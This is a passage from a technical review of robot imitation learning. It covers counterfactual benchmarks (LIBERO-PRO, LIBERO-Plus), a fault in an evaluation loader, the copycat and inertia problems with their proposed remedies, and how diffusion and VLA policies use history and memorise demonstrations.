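LIBERO-PRO also has a position test for the Object suite that shifts the target object by increasing distances. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 fail once the shift exceeds 0.2 "units", and that π0.5 keeps working up to about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal calculated from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres, so the two limits are 14 and about 28 centimetres. They then ran π0.5 and their own policy, RageVLA, for 200 episodes at each distance. RageVLA is a much smaller model that trains on rearranged demonstrations and receives an explicit list of object positions. The table gives success rates in per cent for shifts along the two axes of the tabletop.

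| Shift | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis | RageVLA, x axis | RageVLA, y axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 86.5 | 49.5 |
| 35 cm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 26.0 |

At 35 centimetres, at least half of the episodes were impossible for any policy. In some tasks the target is beyond the arm's reach, in others the basket is no longer on the table, and one file does not load. RageVLA solved 83 per cent of the solvable episodes along one axis and 52 per cent along the other, while π0.5 solved none.

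The gradual decline rules out the simplest form of copying, in which the gripper always closes at the same point. Such a gripper would miss a bottle 7 centimetres from its usual place, but π0.5 picked it up nine times in ten. π0.5 evidently uses its cameras to correct its aim, but only within a limited distance of the object's usual place.

### Absent targets and meaningless instructions

Zhou and colleagues also describe several tests without giving success rates. In the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", they removed the bottle, and the policy still made the grasping motion where the bottle normally stands. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the policy grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", it moved almost exactly as before.

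These tests reveal motions that do not depend on the target being present. They provide weaker evidence about which object the policy would choose if the correct one were elsewhere on the table. The demonstrations also contain no examples of a robot staying still because a request makes no sense, so even a policy that detected the problem would not have learned how to respond. In the Object suite, the scene alone also identifies the task.

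In another test, the policy put a bowl on a stove and turned on the stove when asked for each separately, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a lack of compositional reasoning, because the policy could perform each motion but did not do one after the other.

### Why robustness to a new colour proves little

If a tester repaints the salad dressing bottle and the policy still picks it up, the policy may have recognised the bottle by its shape. It may equally have gone to the place where the bottle always stands, without using the bottle's appearance. LIBERO-PRO's object change keeps the instruction and the positions fixed, so a policy that does either one passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that overfitting explains most of the apparent robustness to new appearances and new wording.

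A low score is not much easier to interpret. In tests by Chen and colleagues, altered objects lowered π0.5's success on the Long suite from 91.8 to 66.8 per cent and GR00T-N1.7's from 89.0 to 54.6 per cent. Appearance therefore affects what these policies do, but a policy may still react to an unfamiliar texture without ever having used texture to tell objects apart.

A test can show whether a policy uses an attribute only if the correct action depends on that attribute. For example, a tester can set out a red cup and a blue cup of the same shape, ask for the red one, then swap the colours without moving the cups and repeat the request. A policy that uses colour now reaches for the other cup, while a policy that ignores colour repeats its first movement. Both arrangements must appear equally often, so that always reaching left succeeds in exactly half of the trials and a score near 50 per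 cent means that colour had no influence. The same design works for size, with two bowls that swap sizes and a request for "the larger bowl".

### An instruction that never reached the policy

Each altered task in LIBERO-PRO has a scene file that contains the new instruction and the new condition for success. Chen and colleagues found that the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which had not changed. In the task test, the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. In the wording test, the policy received the original wording, so the test repeated the unaltered benchmark.

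The benchmark's maintainers acknowledged the problem and recommend reading the instruction from the scene file, which Chen and colleagues did. To check that the altered tasks were feasible, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that takes the target's name from the instruction it receives and picks up the object using its true position in the simulator. The program completed 90 of 100 episodes of the task test in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeds in 11 per cent.

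With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeds on new tasks 26 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1 per cent on the leaderboard. Singh and Kanjilal quote another re-evaluation of the same model, posted in a discussion thread, in which the score rose from 4 to 26 per cent once the policy received the new instruction. That re-evaluation's results for the four suites are within about a point of those of Chen and colleagues. π0.5 remains robust to paraphrases after the correction, at 96 per cent.

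Singh and Kanjilal could not determine where each of the other leaderboard entries got its instructions, so the zeros for OpenVLA and π0 on new tasks are uncertain. The two models' zeros on swapped positions are unaffected, because that test keeps the original instruction. The fault may also explain why the policy moved as usual in the test with nonsense instructions. If Zhou and colleagues passed those instructions through the same code, the policy received its normal instruction instead.

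The public release also lacks the files for the environment test. Chen and colleagues left that test out. Singh and Kanjilal generated their own files with the benchmark's code, which moves each task to a living-room table. Five tasks in the Long suite already take place there, so the test doesn't change them.

A further weakness is the headline score, which is the mean over 20 combinations of suite and change. In 12 of the 20, the required action stays the same, so a policy that flawlessly repeated its demonstrated motions could score 60 per cent without passing a single counterfactual test. OpenVLA scored its 52 per cent in this way. Some leaderboard entries also omit the environment test, so their totals average only 16 combinations. This lowers the highest score that pure repetition can reach to 50 per cent and makes the totals hard to compare.

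### Scores in late 2026

The most unusual policy tested is a general reasoning model that controls the arm directly. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the open model Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's state, writes out its reasoning, and gives the gripper's next position and orientation. It learned the LIBERO tasks by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

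The table compares it with three policies trained on demonstrations, giving success rates in per cent averaged over the four suites. The figures for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 are Chen and colleagues' results with the corrected instructions. Singh and Kanjilal also gave RageVLA the new instructions.

| Policy | Original tasks | Wording | Object | Position (swapped) | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |
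| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| RageVLA | 96 | 93 | 72 | 59 | 52 |
| Reasoning model | 74 | 73 | 60 | 58 | 57 |

The reasoning model is the weakest of the four on the original tasks, but it loses only about 17 points on each counterfactual change, while π0.5 loses about 70. Rewards alone probably do not explain this, since further reinforcement learning on LIBERO barely changed the counterfactual scores of a π0.5 policy that had first cloned the demonstrations. The reasoning model also differs in never having imitated the benchmark's trajectories and in reasoning at length before every move. The comparison does not show which difference matters more. Reasoning clearly helps, since the model's success on the original tasks drops from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent at a low reasoning setting. But it also slows the robot, taking about 4.3 seconds per move on a fast data-centre chip.

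Tang and colleagues report a wider gap on new tasks, with the reasoning model at 57.4 per cent and π0.5 at 0.75, but they took π0.5's figure from the original LIBERO-PRO results, which probably reflect the loader fault. Their averages over the four kinds of change are 62.1 per cent for the reasoning model and 53.3 for π0.5. With the corrected figures, π0.5's average rises to about 59. The two models then look almost equal on average, although the reasoning model completes more than twice as many counterfactual tests as π0.5.

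Under the same protocol, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 80.6 and 76.2 per cent of the original LIBERO tasks at maximum reasoning effort. A general model can therefore operate the arm, but the original tasks don't test how it would respond to a swap.

Averages over suites conceal large differences too. The next table separates them for the three policies trained on demonstrations.

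| Suite | π0.5, swap | π0.5, new task | GR00T-N1.7, swap | GR00T-N1.7, new task | RageVLA, swap | RageVLA, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 47 | 53 | 1 | 51 | 53 | 51 |
| Object | 18 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 96 |
| Goal | 34 | 21 | 2 | 10 | 36 | 20 |
| Long | 9 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 51 | 42 |

RageVLA's lead over π0.5 comes almost entirely from the Object and Long suites. On Goal, where the tasks differ only in their instructions, the two policies perform equally well. On Spatial, GR00T-N1.7 completes half of the new tasks but hardly any of the swapped scenes. Because it so rarely reaches a moved object, it is probably not locating the target in each new scene, and motions it learned in training may happen to satisfy some of the new goals.

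Language models that write robot programs do better still, according to Singh and Kanjilal. They cite ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task. With its strongest model, ASPIRE comes close to full success on swapped positions and new tasks. Its scores are not directly comparable, because it uses its own test layouts and additional depth and segmentation data. On the Goal suite's position test, ASPIRE's two most successful models needed roughly an hour and $12 to $18 per task to produce the program.

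### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus, a separate benchmark by Senyu Fei and colleagues, alters LIBERO along seven dimensions. Most of them are nuisance changes:

| Dimension | Does the required action change? |
|---|---|
| Camera | No |
| Lighting | No |
| Background | No |
| Sensor noise | No |
| Instruction wording | No |
| Object layout | Yes, if the target or its destination moves |
| Robot's initial state | The target and goal stay the same, but the arm needs a different path to reach them |

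A policy that copies extensively can therefore still get a high total on LIBERO-Plus. Tang and colleagues cite a LIBERO-Plus score of about 86 per cent for π0.5, only 11.2 points below its LIBERO result. Their own model dropped by a similar amount, to about 62 per cent. The two models respond very differently when LIBERO-PRO swaps objects or changes the task, but the LIBERO-Plus totals don't show this difference.

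A drop in performance when the robot's starting pose changes does not necessarily mean that a policy is copying. A policy that replays recorded movements from a new starting pose will end up in the wrong place, but this was also the hardest dimension for the reasoning model, which lost 36.5 points despite having no demonstrations to copy.

LIBERO-Plus measures something the original LIBERO benchmark misses. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several policies on 1,506 of its altered tasks. FastWAM, which builds on a video-generation model, scored 97.0 per cent on LIBERO but 55.3 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. ImageWAM, which builds on an image-editing model, scored 92.9 and 65.3 per cent. When they trained the same two architectures to predict features of future camera images instead of generating the images, FastWAM's LIBERO-Plus score rose to 64.5 per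 cent and ImageWAM's to 80.0 per cent. Most of the alterations leave the demonstrated action correct, so these gains are mainly evidence of more robust perception.

### Counterfactual tests on real robots

The split between nuisance and counterfactual changes also appears in Chen and colleagues' experiment with a real robot arm. The π0.5 policy trained on 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout had to put one of four objects into a box. It succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout, in 19 of 20 with a reworded instruction, and in 9 of 10 with a differently coloured can or box. When they swapped the coffee can and the coke can, it succeeded in 4 of 20.

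A new pairing of familiar objects and skills can have the same effect. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana 5 centimetres back, then asked for the banana to be turned. The VLA models π0.5 and OTTER performed the demonstrated pairs almost perfectly but could not reliably apply a skill to the other object. Both objects and both skills were familiar, so the policies failed because they could not vary the skill independently of the object.

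Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, tested whether policies can count. Their benchmark uses an inexpensive arm inside a photographic light box, so that other laboratories can rebuild the same scenes for about 1,050 dollars. They trained seven policies on 500 demonstrations of ten tasks, one of which was shaking pepper onto a plate. The demonstrations showed one shake and three shakes, and the test asked for two. The policies went on shaking and did not put the pepper back on the table. (The paper's own task list gives different numbers: one to three shakes in training, and four or five in the test.)

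Each policy had only five runs per task, so the scores support only cautious conclusions. π0.5 succeeded in two of five shaking runs with familiar counts and in two of five with new ones. Across all seven policies and the three counting tasks (shaking, lifting a bowl and pressing a button), success fell from 13 of 105 runs with familiar counts to 4 of 105 with new ones. The policies had barely learned the demonstrated counts, so they had little skill to transfer. Endless shaking also doesn't look like a copy of a demonstrated trajectory, because every demonstration ended with the pepper back on the table. A simpler explanation is that the policies lack memory. The second shake looks much like the first, and a policy that receives only the current images and joint angles has no record of how many shakes it has already made.

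## Repeating the previous action

Past images could help a policy count pepper shakes, and driving policies need them because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. But past images also show what the robot or car was just doing, and an expert's next action is usually close to the previous one. A policy can therefore predict most recorded actions by inferring the previous action and repeating it. This is the simplest form of copying because the policy doesn't have to store whole sequences of movements.

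### The traffic-light example

Suppose a recording of an expert driver has 100 time steps. The expert holds the brake at a red light for the first 60, then accelerates for the remaining 40 after the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action can't predict the first action, which has no predecessor, but it gets 98 of the other 99 right. It misses only step 61, where the expert switches from braking to accelerating.

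The policy gets the same score on other recordings of this kind, so testing it on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem. When the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own. The car starts with the brake on, so the policy keeps braking and the car never moves.

Unlike the red-cup demonstrations, this recording separates the two rules, but only at step 61, which is one prediction in 99. A policy that read the light perfectly would make no errors, but real networks are imperfect. If a policy misreads the light in 2 per cent of frames, its error rate is about twice that of the policy that repeats the previous action and never drives, so repetition gets the lower loss.

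### Causal confusion and the inertia problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitation-learning policy more information can make it worse. In its example, a car's dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the whole view, including the dashboard, can learn to brake when the indicator is on. A policy trained with the dashboard masked out has to rely on the road, and it drives better. The first policy treats the indicator as a cause of braking, when it is an effect. Causal confusion is the mistake of relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

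To produce the effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in two simulated control problems and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies with and without this addition had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, and all of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When run in the environment, the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, adding the number improved the held-out loss but lowered the game score.

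The paper also reproduces a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two policies received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy that predicted the expert better drove about half as far and collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

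Experiments can reveal which inputs caused the expert's actions, which demonstrations alone can't do. For example, switching the brake indicator on by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses experiments. They train a single network with randomly chosen inputs masked out, so that it contains one policy for every subset of the inputs. They then either run policies with different masks and keep the mask that earns the most reward, or ask the expert about the situations in which the policies' actions differ most. On the two control problems, a few tens of trial runs brought performance close to that of policies without the extra input. In Pong, the selected mask kept the ball and paddles and dropped the number. The method requires first separating the observation into a few dozen meaningful features, which is hard for realistic camera images.

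Codevilla and colleagues had already described the traffic-light failure in driving research in 2019, calling it the inertia problem. Once the car has stopped, the policy often keeps it stationary. In demonstrations, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next.

### The copycat problem and its test

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and used the traffic light to explain it. They expect a policy to become a copycat when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. The policy doesn't need the previous action as an explicit input, because it can often infer that action from two successive frames.

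One test measures how well past actions alone predict the next one. It records the policy's actions as it runs and trains a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, then does the same with the expert's actions. If the network's error is much lower for the policy than for the expert, the policy's actions depend on its past actions more than they should.

The policies controlled six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and received joint positions, but not velocities, from two successive moments. For the four-legged Ant, the mean squared error was 0.069 on the expert's actions and 0.0066 on the policy's. Wen and colleagues report that across the six tasks, the error on the policy's actions was between 3 and 30 per cent of the error on the expert's. In one run, a two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some policies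 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

Wen and colleagues also found that the policies with the most predictable actions tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. However, the comparison covers only six tasks, and Ant is a clear exception. Its policy had the second most predictable actions relative to its expert but earned 75 per cent of the expert's reward. The prediction error is also low for any policy that hardly moves, whatever the reason, so the test works best when combined with observing what the policy does.

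### Removing the previous action from the features

The remedy in the 2020 paper splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the recent observations into a feature vector $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns those features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, is trained to predict the previous action from the features. The encoder is trained to produce features that improve the decoder's output and make the adversary's predictions worse.

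An encoder that hid everything about the previous action would also hide much of what predicts the next one, since the two are usually alike. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct current action $a_t$ as well. With a prediction loss $\mathcal L$ and a weight $\alpha$, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(F(e_t),a_t)-\alpha\,\mathcal L(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1})\big]$$

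While the light stays red, the adversary can predict from the current action that the previous one was braking, so the encoder gets no benefit from removing that information. When the light turns green and the driver accelerates, the current action no longer reveals the earlier braking, so the encoder benefits from removing it. The full method also penalises the total amount of information that passes from encoder to decoder.

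The table compares ordinary cloning with this method. Prediction errors from the copycat test are percentages of the expert's error, so a low figure indicates repetition.

| Task | Error, ordinary cloning | Error, after removal | Reward, ordinary cloning | Reward, after removal | Reward, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10 | 32 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 12 | 26 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
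| Humanoid | 3 | 19 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 22 | 205 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 19 | 124 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 | 55 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Rewards rose on all six tasks, though the reward on Humanoid remained far below the expert's. On Reacher and Walker2d, the policy's actions became less predictable than the expert's, so the method may remove more than it should.

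The usual validation loss can be badly misleading, as another measurement on Hopper shows. A policy trained with the adversary but without the information penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's held-out actions, yet it earned more than twice the reward.

The method did not carry over well to camera images, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Weighting the moments of change

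A simpler approach is to give step 61 more weight in training. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) first trains a small network to predict the expert's actions from earlier actions alone. Where the network makes a large error, the expert probably responded to something in the scene. The policy then trains on the usual loss, with extra weight on those steps.

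In the traffic-light recording, give step 61 a weight of $W$ and each of the other 98 predictions a weight of 1. The weighted error of the policy that repeats is then

$$\frac{W}{98+W}$$

If its mistakes are equally likely at every step, the policy that misreads the light in 2 per cent of frames still has an expected error of 2 per cent after weighting. Repetition has a higher error once $W$, the weight on change points, exceeds 2, and its error reaches 4.9 per cent at $W=5$. Without weights, according to Wen and colleagues, training favours copying when the proportion of change points in the data is lower than the best driving policy's error rate.

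The test used CARLA, a realistic simulator of city driving, with dense traffic. In one version the policy received the car's speed, and in the other it had to infer the speed from earlier frames. The table gives the percentage of test routes completed.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| With earlier frames | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| With earlier frames and weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 |

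Earlier frames reduced success when the policy already had its speed as an input and increased it when the policy didn't. Even without the speed input, weighting added 11 points, so history can improve a policy that still copies the previous action. When the speed was available, weighting only brought the policy back to the level of one that received a single frame.

Very large weights made the policy worse at ordinary driving, and it sometimes failed to stay in its lane. The method could also give the greatest weight to errors in the recordings, because a mistaken label looks like a sudden change of action.

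### Priming and predicting the change

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen et al., 2022) gives the main network a more useful shortcut than repeating the previous action. A small module makes a rough prediction of the action from the latest frame alone, and the main network receives this prediction along with the full history. Both are trained on the expert's actions. Because the module doesn't see earlier frames, it can't use them to infer the previous action. Using the module's prediction is also easier for the main network than recovering the previous action by comparing frames.

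The explanation relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple functions of their inputs first. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two curves, $1.5x^5+2x$ and $1.5x^4+2x$, which nearly coincide for $x$ between 0 and 1 and diverge above 1. They trained networks on points from the first curve in the range 0 to 1, giving each network either $x^5$ or $x^4$ as an additional input. Between 1 and 2, the network given $x^5$ followed the first curve and the network given $x^4$ followed the second, although both had the same training labels.

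They compared priming with the earlier remedies on 100 routes in CARLA, with the speed withheld. The comparison includes DAgger, which repeatedly runs the partly trained policy, asks an expert for the correct action in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

| Method | Routes completed | Routes timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary cloning with history | 34.1 | 36.1 |
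| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| Weighted change points | 41.9 | 24.8 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 23.0 |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 |

Timeouts are a typical result of the inertia problem, since a car that stays still runs out of time without hitting anything. Priming reduced them almost to the level of the policy without history, which can't copy its past actions but often speeds and crashes. When the small module received the whole history, timeouts rose again to 28.9, so most of the benefit comes from restricting the module to the latest frame.

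*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang et al., 2022) trains one module to predict the change in action, $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$, from past frames. A second network combines the module's internal features $m_t$ with the latest frame to predict the action itself. Gradients from the second network do not flow back into the module, so the ordinary imitation loss cannot train it to encode the previous action in $m_t$.

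Ideally, $m_t$ would carry as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous action already supplies. Since $a_t$ and $r_t$ differ only by $a_{t-1}$, that quantity satisfies

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t,a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training only has to reduce the uncertainty about $r_t$ given $m_t$. At the traffic light, the correct change is zero in 98 of the 99 predictions. The module could score well by always predicting zero, but this would leave the second network with the latest frame, in which the light is green. Chuang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in CARLA and MuJoCo, but acknowledge that the objective isn't guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action. For instance, a driver who is already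 braking fully can't brake any harder, so the previous action still helps to predict the change.

### What interaction with an expert adds

An expert can act on information that the recordings don't show directly. Suppose a demonstrator knows which of two buttons opens a door and presses it repeatedly, and a lamp gives an unreliable signal after each press. In the recordings, the previous press is always correct, so a cloned policy can learn to repeat it and ignore the lamp. When the policy runs on its own, its first press is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the policy keeps pressing the same button, because in training the previous press always came from an expert who knew the correct one.

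Interactive training breaks this pattern. When the policy practises during training and the expert supplies the correct answers, the data includes the policy's wrong presses, each labelled with the right button. The policy's last press then predicts little about the right button, while the lamp's signals gradually reveal it.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analyse this kind of problem in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their setting, the learner lacks information that the expert has, but can infer it from a long enough history. They prove that learners that act during training are better able to match the expert in the long run than learners trained only on recordings. This can hold even if the learner cannot query the expert, provided it can compare its own behaviour with the demonstrations. The advantage depends on the history eventually revealing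 the missing information.

The experiments on copycat policies partly support this. On Walker2d, DAgger reached a reward of 2,170 with 1,000 expert queries, compared with 1,296 for adversarial removal and 2,428 for the expert. But in the 2021 CARLA experiments where the policy was not given the speed, 120,000 queries raised the success rate only from 25.7 to 28.3 per cent, much less than weighting did without any queries.

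### Long histories in diffusion policies

Including history in the input still makes some current robot policies perform worse, but repeating the previous action is no longer the usual reason. Many leading models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, avoid the problem by taking only the current observation, so they have no memory of earlier events.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat test on three simulated manipulation tasks: Square, Tool Hang and Transport. Consistent with the 2020 paper, policies trained by ordinary regression produced more predictable actions than the expert did. For diffusion policies, the dependence on past actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

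The table gives success rates in per cent on these tasks and three others. Policies without history received two frames, and the others received 16.

| Task | Regression, no history | Regression, history | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 64 | 31 | 67 | 59 | 62 |
| Square | 19 | 78 | 79 | 17 | 89 |
| Tool Hang | 14 | 40 | 51 | 0 | 75 |
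| Transport | 48 | 51 | 60 | 0 | 67 |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 43 | 100 | 28 | 20 | 98 |
| Long-horizon Square | 0 | 89 | 12 | 3 | 93 |

History helped the regression policies on five of the six tasks, including all three on which their actions were more predictable than the expert's, so highly predictable actions don't prove that history has made a policy worse. With history, the diffusion policies succeeded less often on every task but didn't show the copycat pattern. Low predictability isn't necessarily a good sign either, since erratic movements also produce it.

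Torne and colleagues propose past-token prediction, which trains the policy to predict its past actions together with the future ones. Adversarial removal takes the seemingly opposite approach of hiding the previous action. Knowing past actions is harmful only if the policy repeats them when the scene requires a different action, and in tasks with several stages they help show how far the robot has got. Just supplying the past 16 actions as input did not bring the same improvement. When the policy runs, it can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the actions it took. On three difficult tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to five raised success by about 5 per cent.

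Part of the harm may come from how these policies were trained. To save memory, Torne and colleagues trained the image encoder on short histories and then froze it. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that this substantially weakens a policy's use of history, and they instead train the encoder on all the frames together.

### Action chunks and key frames

Longer action chunks also weaken the incentive to copy the previous action. Suppose a gripper stays open for part of a 100-step recording and then closes, and the images show in advance when it will need to close. A policy that repeats its last command is wrong in 1 of 99 single-step predictions. If it predicts chunks of 10 commands and the gripper closes well away from either end of the recording, it is wrong in 55 of 900 predicted commands, or about 6 per cent. Longer chunks help much less in the traffic light example, because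 the earlier frames don't show when the light will change, so even a policy that reads the light correctly can't predict the switch.

Mark and colleagues tested chunk length on a simulated task in which a robot enters a seven-digit password while keeping track of its progress. They trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed, using the policy's internal features. When they moved from expert recordings to the policy's own runs, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold for policies trained on chunks of 10 actions and 2.9-fold for chunks of 50. A policy trained on chunks of 50 still had an advantage when it executed only 10 actions at a time, so the benefit comes at least partly from learning to predict longer chunks.

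Mark and colleagues then trained the image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed, which is exactly what the task requires the policy to remember. This improved its accuracy on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs, accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and task success fell from 56 to 19 per cent. They conclude that the main obstacle is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations contain few of the fumbles and retries that occur when a policy is in control.

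Their method, Big Picture Policies, therefore shortens the history to a few important moments. For each task, a person specifies which events matter, such as a handful of marshmallows dropping into a bowl. A vision-language model checks the wrist-camera images for these events once a second, and the policy receives the first frame of each event along with the current observation. Two runs with different numbers of failed grasps then give the policy nearly the same input. The table shows percentage success rates on a real two-armed robot.

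| Policy | Searching drawers for a key | Two handfuls of marshmallows | Replacing a mug | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Full history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Full history with past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Key frames | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

Adding the full history reduced success on two tasks, even with chunks of 50 actions and a jointly trained encoder. In the marshmallow task, the policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after the first grasp had worked. In both cases, the policy continued a familiar sequence despite what the cameras showed.

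Past-token prediction helped where the arm's past positions reveal the stage of the task, as in the puzzle. It did not help with the drawers, because the arm pulls away the same way after finding no key as it does after failing to grasp one. On the mug task, the full-history policy did worse than the key-frame policy at first but caught up once it had enough demonstrations. The key-frame policy can also fail, because the vision-language model sometimes counts a drop as successful when the robot was holding nothing, and the robot then stops too early.

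### Recurrent memory in VLA models

A policy can also carry forward a summary of the past instead of storing frames. *μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory tokens to OpenVLA, and the model updates them at every step and passes them to the next. The model could in principle fill this memory with its own predicted actions, so *μVLA* blocks the memory tokens from reading the part of the network that produces actions.

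On five simulated tasks that require memory, such as choosing a cube of a colour shown earlier, average success was 42 per cent for the standard model and 84 per cent for the best recurrent version. Replacing the memory with random noise cut success on the five-colour version of the cube task from 94 to 9 per cent, so the policy was using the memory. The same model without memory tokens reached 85 per cent when it received the episode's first frame at every step, so most of these tasks required remembering only one image.

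The evidence that blocking the action tokens matters is weaker. The researchers removed the block only in a version that updates its memory by a running average, and the mean success rate on the five tasks was 57 per cent with or without the block. This result gives no sign that copied actions were a serious problem in that version, but the researchers didn't test the best version without the block.

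Adding memory can leave performance nearly unchanged on tasks that don't require it. One recurrent version completed 96.2 per cent of the ordinary LIBERO tasks, compared with 97.1 per cent for the model without memory, but the running-average version completed only 44.8 per cent. That recurrent version's success rate on the Long suite fell from 95.8 to 5.4 per cent when it executed whole chunks, because its memory then updated once per chunk, whereas in training it had updated once per step.

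## Recalling stored trajectories

A policy that receives only the current camera images isn't given its previous action to repeat, but it can still copy by recalling a whole demonstrated movement. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion policies trained on small datasets work mainly this way. On their account, the network finds the training image closest to the current one in its internal representation, then outputs the action sequence recorded with that image. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new images and repeats the lookup, so it reacts to its surroundings without generating new movements.

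The lookup policy that Chen and colleagues describe uses the instruction to select a movement, whereas this one uses the image. If someone moves a cup from one demonstrated position to another, an image lookup finds a different recording and the robot still succeeds. The robot fails when no recording contains the right movement, or when the most similar image comes from a situation that required a different movement.

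### How denoising can end on a recording

Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million parameters, about as many as some image generators trained on billions of pictures, but they learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. He and colleagues illustrate the consequence with networks trained to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with 9.5 million parameters copied its training points when it was given 20 of them, but generated the whole outline when it was given 100,000. A network with about 146 parameters produced scattered points when trained on 20 points and a hexagon when trained on 100,000.

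The flow-matching loss shows why a large network can end up copying. Suppose the dataset contains $N$ equally common action chunks, $A_1,\dots,A_N$, for exactly the same observation. The velocity that minimises the loss is then a weighted average of the directions towards them:

$$v^*(A^\tau)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{A_i-A^\tau}{1-\tau}, \qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|A^\tau-\tau A_i\|^2}{2(1-\tau)^2}\right)$$

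A simple example has two stored chunks, each a single number (−1 for left and +1 for right). If the mixture of noise and action is 0.1 halfway through ($\tau=0.5$), the weights are 60 per cent for right and 40 per cent for left. If it is 0.1 at $\tau=0.9$, the weight for left is less than one in 60 million. The last steps therefore pull the output onto one stored chunk.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that a fully trained, sufficiently flexible diffusion model generates only its training samples. Almost every observation in ordinary robot data is unique, so the model has only one stored action chunk to reproduce for each.

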